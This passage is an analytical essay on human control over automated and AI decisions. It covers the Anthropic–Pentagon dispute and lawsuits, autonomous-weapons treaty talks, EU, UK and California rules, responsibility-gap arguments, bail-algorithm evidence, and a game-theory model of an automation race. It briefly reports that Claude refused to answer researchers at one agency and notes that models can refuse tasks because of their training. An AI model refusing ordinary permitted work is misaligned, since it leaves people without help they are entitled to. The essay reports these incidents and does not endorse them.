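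That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them.

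Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. The two sides therefore disagreed less about present plans than about who could rule such weapons out. Permission for "all lawful uses" would include a fully autonomous weapon that had passed the directive's reviews. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that forces face operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That concern is serious if the supplier can switch off or alter a model in use, but weaker if it has only a contract clause. Even then, the model can still refuse a task because of its training.

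Anthropic held to its position, and on 27 February President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. One statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it.

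The other statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not because of Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith.

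The courts also drew different conclusions from the evidence about Claude's reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin described what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the ordinary commercial model, and said Anthropic helped fix the problem. The appeals court also cited evidence that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms. That evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

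The appeals ruling leaves the ban on Claude in Pentagon contracts in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. The lawsuits concern the power to exclude a supplier, so even a final judgment would not establish how much human control a weapon needs.

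### The weapons conference of November 2026

States have discussed that question for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference, held about every five years, ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements for a set of rules on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, had called for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol based on that work.

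The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an "instrument," which could mean a treaty or voluntary guidelines. In 2028 the experts are to recommend which of the two it should be. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The director of Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk, and her coalition complained that delegates had shut observers out of many discussions.

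The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what most others want. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. Governments that resist new rules argue that existing humanitarian law is adequate. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries speaking for a treaty at the conference, and in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

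Supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. Campaigners against landmines and cluster bombs went outside the convention for similar reasons and obtained treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither. Even a protocol agreed by consensus in Geneva would bind only the states that accepted it. Supporters therefore face a choice between a stricter text that the main developers of these weapons may ignore and a weaker one that they might sign.

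### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan usually counts as such a decision. A firm may still automate the decision if a contract makes that necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A bank can therefore have software refuse a loan application, provided that a person will reconsider it later if the applicant asks.

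Firms could try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. In response, European data protection authorities said in guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. If the court had agreed, neither firm would have had to explain the result properly, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

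Under the ruling, a score can count as the decision if the bank relies on it strongly enough, even when a person signs the refusal. This makes the ruling difficult to evade by having staff approve scores without review. But it gives no figure for how strong the reliance must be. Suppose that loan officers overturn only 2 of every 100 refusals that a score suggests. They may be accepting the score without thought, or the score may be right 98 times in 100. The bank relies on the score equally in both cases, so the score may still count as the decision even if an officer checks it carefully and agrees.

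Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring and many tools for managing workers, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each result, so a human on the loop can be enough. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

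These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Article 22 still applies.

Britain kept the EU's data protection rules after Brexit but relaxed the one on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms may now make most significant decisions automatically without one of the special justifications that Article 22 requires, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about such decisions, offer human intervention and let people contest the decisions. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify further what counts as meaningful involvement.

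California's 2026 law on dismissals covers employers who let AI alone decide to dismiss a worker. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025 because he thought its notice requirements too broad, also covered the harder case of a manager who approves whatever the software proposes. It would have required employers who relied mainly on software to have a reviewer examine its output and gather other relevant information. A rule against decisions made only by AI is easy to avoid unless it also defines what the person must contribute.

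California's privacy regulations contain such a definition, which businesses must apply to significant decisions from January 2027. The table compares it with the other rules.

| Rule | What the person must do or be able to do | Approval of every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon | No |
| EU Article 22, with official guidance | Consider all relevant data, with authority and competence to change the result | Yes, unless an exception applies |
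| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand the system, interpret and override its output, and stop it | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | Take a "meaningful" part in the decision | Usually not, but people can ask for review |
| California privacy regulations | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | No, but firms without such a person have extra duties |

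California's definition is the most useful of these for a firm checking whether its human review is real, because it requires the reviewer to have both authority and information beyond the machine's output. But it doesn't set a standard for how well the reviewer performs, so a bank could satisfy it with an officer whose review adds more errors than it removes. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

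### The argument that nobody is to blame

Rules about human control are meant to prevent errors, but some will still happen. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of them. His premise was that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considered who could be responsible when an autonomous weapon, acting on what it has learned, kills people it should have spared.

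The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience will do things they could not predict. The commander ordered its use but did not choose the victims and could not foresee who they would be. Blaming the machine achieves nothing, because a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. Sparrow compared such a weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for his officers to control him fully but cannot fairly be blamed himself. He concluded that using these weapons would be wrong. Later writers call the problem the responsibility gap.

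The argument is strongest when a well-tested weapon fails in a way that nobody had reason to test for. In that case, the gap that Sparrow describes remains. Testing can show how often many other errors will occur, even if nobody can predict each one. If tests show that a drone will wrongly attack about one civilian vehicle per mission, a commander who launches it accepts that rate, even though he cannot know which vehicle it will attack. If nobody has measured the rate, he can fairly be held responsible for launching the drone without knowing it.

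Military lawyers often reply by citing command responsibility, the doctrine that commanders answer for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of them and did not act. The doctrine fits machines badly because it presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. A commander's responsibility for his own decision is a better basis for accountability. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine takes this approach. NDTV reports that it makes commanders responsible for the effects of attacks and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. Criminal liability is still hard to establish, because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, and an honest mistake involves neither.

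Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer should accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of holding the post. This partly answers Sparrow's complaint about fairness, since the officer has agreed to the risk. It would also give her a strong reason to demand good tests. But an officer who did everything right would still take the blame for an accident, which may be unjust and only a way of finding someone to punish.

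Under international law, a state must make reparation for violations by its armed forces, even if no court has determined which officer or engineer was at fault. Victims have trouble using this rule because they can seldom sue a foreign government themselves. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, American manufacturers of military equipment have also generally escaped liability for design defects if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about.

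Commercial law leaves a smaller gap in accountability because it more often makes a firm pay without identifying a person at fault. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. New EU rules on defective products, which apply to goods sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so its maker can be liable for injuries or damaged property even if it was not careless. The rules do not cover purely financial losses, so a borrower refused a loan because of faulty software must rely on data protection or discrimination law instead.

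Even when people make all the decisions, it can happen that nobody answers for an error. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon punished nobody, because it found a series of mistakes and no crime. Sparrow's argument therefore needs a comparison between the number of errors for which nobody answers now and the number for which nobody would answer after automation. He did not make this comparison, and nobody seems to have counted either group of errors.

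### Blame for the nearest operator

In practice, the wrong person often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system similarly takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases was the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Many accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on a design that returned control to them at the hardest moment.

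A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. US accident investigators found that the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, but Elish's point is that the operator's error is easy to see and punish, while the errors of the people who gave her a monitoring task that humans do badly are spread over many meetings and lines of code.

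The same thing nearly happened to the officer whom an army board wanted to reprimand after the second Patriot shootdown in 2003. The Minab investigation could likewise stop at the officers who bypassed the alerts, or it could extend to those who left the databases unconnected and cut the staff who kept the no-strike list.

Requiring a human in the loop can make the problem worse. If a bank gives reviewers four seconds per case, they catch almost no errors, but its files show that a named person approved each decision. The AI Act partly guards against this by requiring an employer or lender that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. After a wrongful decision, an investigator could then ask how many cases the reviewer had to decide that day and what evidence she could see.

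## The arguments over requiring human approval

Most laws on automated decisions do not require a person to approve every case. Some philosophers and lawyers think a person should approve any decision to kill, or to take away someone's liberty or livelihood. Others think human approval adds errors or makes bad systems look acceptable.

### What a machine cannot recognise

Peter Asaro argued in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that soldiers and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force by itself, however few mistakes it makes. A person can recognise that someone else's life is at stake and decide not to shoot even when the rules allow it, but a program that matches a shape to a target profile can do neither. Human Rights Watch likewise objects that the algorithms in such weapons "reduce people to data points".

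Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on executions, took a similar view in 2013. In a report quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2013), he wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power of life and death over people. If delegating that power is wrong in principle, no level of technical competence can justify it. Heyns also said that taking any life deserves at least some deliberation, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

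The International Committee of the Red Cross shares the moral concern but does not ask for human approval of every shot. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on those whose effects nobody can predict. Other autonomous weapons, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, could still fire by themselves under human supervision, within limits on targets, area and time, and where no civilians are present.

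In courts and welfare offices, the argument is about fairness to individuals. A defendant facing jail can reasonably object if the court considers only how people with similar records behaved. She may have an explanation that the software has no field for.

Sharkey (2018) points out that other weapons also compromise human dignity and that the concept is ambiguous, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* instead urges campaigners to put dignity first. An artillery shell doesn't recognise the value of a life either, but defenders of the dignity argument can reply that someone chose its target, whereas nobody chooses the particular people an autonomous weapon attacks. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons also dehumanise the people who use them, because killing becomes an authorised routine and moral restraint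 weakens.

This reply is a better argument against autonomous weapons than for requiring human approval. The Israeli officers who approved names from Lavender said they often spent about 20 seconds on each, which leaves little time for the deliberation Heyns asked for. If Asaro and Heyns are right, someone has to think about the particular person who will die, and a rule that requires only approval cannot ensure that.

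Their principle can also lead to more deaths. If a machine would wrongly kill five civilians in the same campaign and soldiers would wrongly kill ten, the principle still favours using the soldiers, so five more civilians die.

### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to fire first to save itself, and it doesn't panic or take revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about one in ten soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. He designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and blocks unlawful ones. He has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can obey those laws better than soldiers do.

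The evidence on bail is much better. US judges decide whether to jail a defendant before trial largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model to make the same prediction from New York City records. They could observe outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released, just as a lender can observe repayment only by people who received loans.

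They dealt with this gap by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, which was possible because courts assigned cases more or less at random. They started with everyone the lenient judges had released. The model then picked the riskiest of these people to jail, until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. The researchers knew how everyone in this group had behaved after release, so they could count the offences and missed court dates that each method would have prevented.

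In a simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court. The model could reduce racial disparities at the same time. If the second figure held in a city where judges jail 10,000 people a year, the judges would be jailing about 4,200 of them without reducing crime. Letting judges overrule the model might not help much, since most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

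Critics can reply that the comparison depends on what counts as an error. A judge may also consider a defendant's job or children, which a model that predicts only missed court dates ignores. Kleinberg and colleagues partly answered this by checking other outcomes, and found that violent crime fell too. But theirs was a simulation with one carefully built model, and a court that buys a badly built tool should not expect the same gains. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021), a later paper by two of the researchers, draws lessons from the justice system.

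Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for weapons. An army seldom learns who was in a vehicle it destroyed, so it lacks the records that a court keeps. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, write that there is no evidence that AI-enabled targeting is reducing civilian casualties. *Crimes of Dispassion* objects that the humane case for autonomous weapons too often relies on an idealised picture of them.

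Arkin's supporters could answer that a ban would stop anyone from finding out whether machines can do better. But an army could test much of his idea without letting a machine decide to kill, by using the governor only to block attacks that officers have ordered. Software errors would block some lawful attacks, but the army would learn how often the software was right.

### Setting bounds in place of approval

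Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, takes a middle position. He accepts that some weapons, such as ships' defensive guns, must act by themselves within limits that people set. But he says that in many uses a person could still authorise targets "without sacrificing much in the way of a time delay", as quoted in a 2026 paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group.

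In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which requires a person to approve each decision. Under the tracking condition, a system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it. Under the tracing condition, at least one person must understand the system well enough to be morally responsible for what it does.

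A drone that attacks lorries whether or not civilians are nearby fails the tracking condition, because the presence of civilians is a reason not to attack. It fails even if an operator who can't see them presses a button every time. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects heading for the ship may meet both conditions, if the captain who switches it on knows what else it could hit.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, reaches a similar position by arguing from military law. He wants the Pentagon to stop classifying systems by whether a human is in or on the loop, because the answer depends on how one defines the task. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance from the car in front. DiNapoli would make meaningful human control the standard for targeting and apply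 it at several stages of a system's development and use. He also quotes Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, who said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

However, the people who set the bounds do not see the individual case, and many people share the task. Annett and Giordano (2026), of the US National Defense University, write in *Losing the Loop* that as systems become more autonomous, authority moves to the people who design, program and authorise them, and it becomes less clear who is responsible for the result. Küsters and Conradie add that supervisors meet neither the tracking nor the tracing condition if they cannot tell why the software flagged a target.

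Narrow limits on a weapon's use remove much of this difficulty. The law requires a captain to judge in advance whether every strike would be lawful, which is possible for a gun at sea, but hardly anyone could do it for a drone that hunts fighters in a town. Testers can also check part of the tracking condition directly, for instance by adding a school bus to a simulated scene and seeing whether the software still recommends the attack.

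### Green's case against nominal oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring a person's approval can do harm. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, some stressed the discretion of staff, and some required "meaningful" oversight. He concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were.

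Part of his explanation is that the task makes little sense. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of reoffending, when sentencing people, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

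Oversight also gives the agency someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor detective work and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Green would require an agency to justify a system before adopting it. It would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and, if staff are to oversee it, that they can do so. Researchers would test this first on members of the public and then on the staff themselves. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. How large a part the algorithm should play depends on how far the decision calls for discretion, and on how trustworthy the algorithm is relative to the stakes:

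| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

Robodebt falls in the top left cell because working out an overpayment takes little discretion, but averaging annual income was an untrustworthy way to do it. To publish a justification, the government would have had to explain how an annual total could prove what someone earned in a fortnight. Deciding whether civilian deaths would be excessive takes a lot of discretion, so even a very good algorithm should play a limited part.

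Institutional reviews can be perfunctory too. When the GAO surveyed ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, four had not identified any risks in operational use. The Australian cabinet proposal for Robodebt left out the lawyers' warning. Slow approval also does harm if the decisions people make now are worse than the algorithm's. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its decisions in other ways. He could put more emphasis on another advantage of his proposal, which is that outsiders can study a published report for weeks, while a person reviewing individual cases may have seconds for each. That advantage is smaller for secret weapons, because only a committee with security clearance could examine them.

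His criticism is better supported by evidence than his remedy. The criticism is somewhat too sweeping, since the child-welfare workers he mentions caught many of an algorithm's errors. He also grants that better training and design could probably improve oversight. But he is right to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that reviewers will catch the mistakes.

### Why rivals automate even when both lose

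Officials who want less human review usually appeal to speed. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of NORAD, told the Senate in 2020 that moving people from in the loop to on the loop would let forces decide "at the speed of relevance". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Hegseth called in 2026 for the Pentagon to adopt AI at "wartime speed". They argue that an army that still reviews its decisions will lose to an enemy that stops reviewing its own and acts first.

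A simple game shows why this argument is hard to resist. Two rival armies, A and B, each choose to keep human review or automate. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

| | B reviews | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A reviews | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B reviews, A gets 4 by automating and only 3 by reviewing. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating and only 1 by reviewing. Whatever B does, A does better by automating, and the same is true of B. Both therefore automate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

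A promise to keep review doesn't help if the other side can't check it. Küsters and Conradie describe such promises as "cheap talk". Now suppose that the armies agree to keep review as long as both do, and that each has a probability *v* of detecting a secret switch in time to automate as well. An army that cheats gets 4 if it escapes notice and 2 if it doesn't, so on average it gets

4(1 − *v*) + 2*v* = 4 − 2*v*

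Keeping the agreement is worth 3, which is more than cheating is worth when *v* is above one half. Inspection can therefore work without being perfect. But if both armies have already automated, neither gains by returning to human review on its own, so they still have to negotiate the agreement.

Reaching a *v* of one half is harder for software than for missiles, which satellites can count. Two AI systems with identical chips and code can behave very differently because of their training. An army could also change the software after an inspection. Küsters and Conradie therefore suggest several partial measures, such as published test results, controls on advanced chips, and a duty to report targeting errors, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. They also want treaties to target systems that leave no record linking an output to a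 human decision. Such a record would help investigators after a strike, but a rival would rarely see it during a war.

Errors can also change the result. Suppose they reduce the payoff from automation by *x*, for example because an army's automated weapons shoot down some of that army's own aircraft. Automating then brings 4 − *x* or 2 − *x*, compared with 3 or 1 for review. If *x* is above 1, both armies keep review without any agreement.

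This works only if the side that automates bears the harm. Knight Capital paid for its own faulty router, but an army that strikes the wrong building may suffer very little. Suppose instead that each army's automation lowers both armies' payoffs by 0.9, because it makes an accidental war more likely. Automating still gains an army 1 and loses it only 0.9, so both automate. Each then gets 2 − 1.8, or 0.2, far less than the 3 each would get if neither automated. Fines and liability help because they make firms and armies pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others.

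Trading firms and lenders face the same temptation, but a regulator can inspect all of them and penalise those that cheat. An exchange can also remove the reward for speed, for instance by collecting orders and matching them in a batch every tenth of a second.

### Which decisions are short of time

The numbers in the game depend on review slowing an army a great deal. Where review slows the army only a little, the army gains little by abandoning it. The times in the table below are rough.

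| Decision | Time before delay does serious harm | Where human judgement fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fire a ship's gun at a missile | Seconds | Deciding when to switch on automatic fire |
| Update a market maker's offer | Well under a thousandth of a second | Setting limits beforehand, watching totals afterwards |
| Block a card payment | About a second | A quick appeal |
| Attack a mobile missile launcher | Minutes | Approval of the target, if the radio link holds |
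| Bomb a building on a prepared list | Hours to days | A check of the evidence, then approval |
| Choose shares for a pension fund | Hours to weeks | Approval of the purchase |
| Refuse a loan | Hours to days for most applicants | Review before the refusal takes effect |
| Claim an old welfare debt | Weeks or more | An investigation before any demand |

The case for automation is strongest in missile defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second crosses the last 1.5 kilometres, roughly the reach of a ship's automatic gun, in five seconds. A crew that first sees it 20 kilometres away has about a minute before it comes within range, which is enough time to switch the gun to automatic but may not be enough to approve each burst. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* would also allow full autonomy for some defensive weapons that attack only objects, but restrict it for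 weapons that kill people.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Its proposal exempts defences that can't wait that long, and lets commanders waive the rule if they notify Congress. The group cites research suggesting that people understand almost nothing of a new situation in under three seconds and gain little after about seven. Some of this research tested drivers looking at traffic, which is far easier to judge than whether a building is still a barracks. Five seconds is much too short to check anything before a planned strike, and the group describes it as a minimum that doesn't guarantee meaningful oversight.

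If an enemy jams the link to a drone, nobody can approve its target, however much time there is. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this loss of contact the strongest operational case for removing people from the immediate loop, but warns that nobody can then recall the weapon if it makes a mistake.

Urgency is a much weaker reason to skip human approval for planned strikes. Küsters and Conradie argue that it did not rule out review in the Minab school strike or in the targeting errors reported from Gaza. At Minab, much of the time pressure came from the decision to hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Planners could have checked buildings months earlier or left them for a later day, so there was little reason to rush them. A commander could argue that a surprise attack works best if it hits everything at once, but that is a good reason to hurry mainly when the targets can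 move, as launchers can.

Market makers do need automatic orders, though mainly because their competitors have them. Lenders also compete on speed, and one that takes a day to answer may lose customers to one that answers in a minute. But the delay hurts the lender only when it loses customers it would have approved. It can approve clear cases at once and have someone examine the refusals, which takes staff time but drives away few good borrowers. Centrelink had no competitors, and some of the debts it claimed were already years old.
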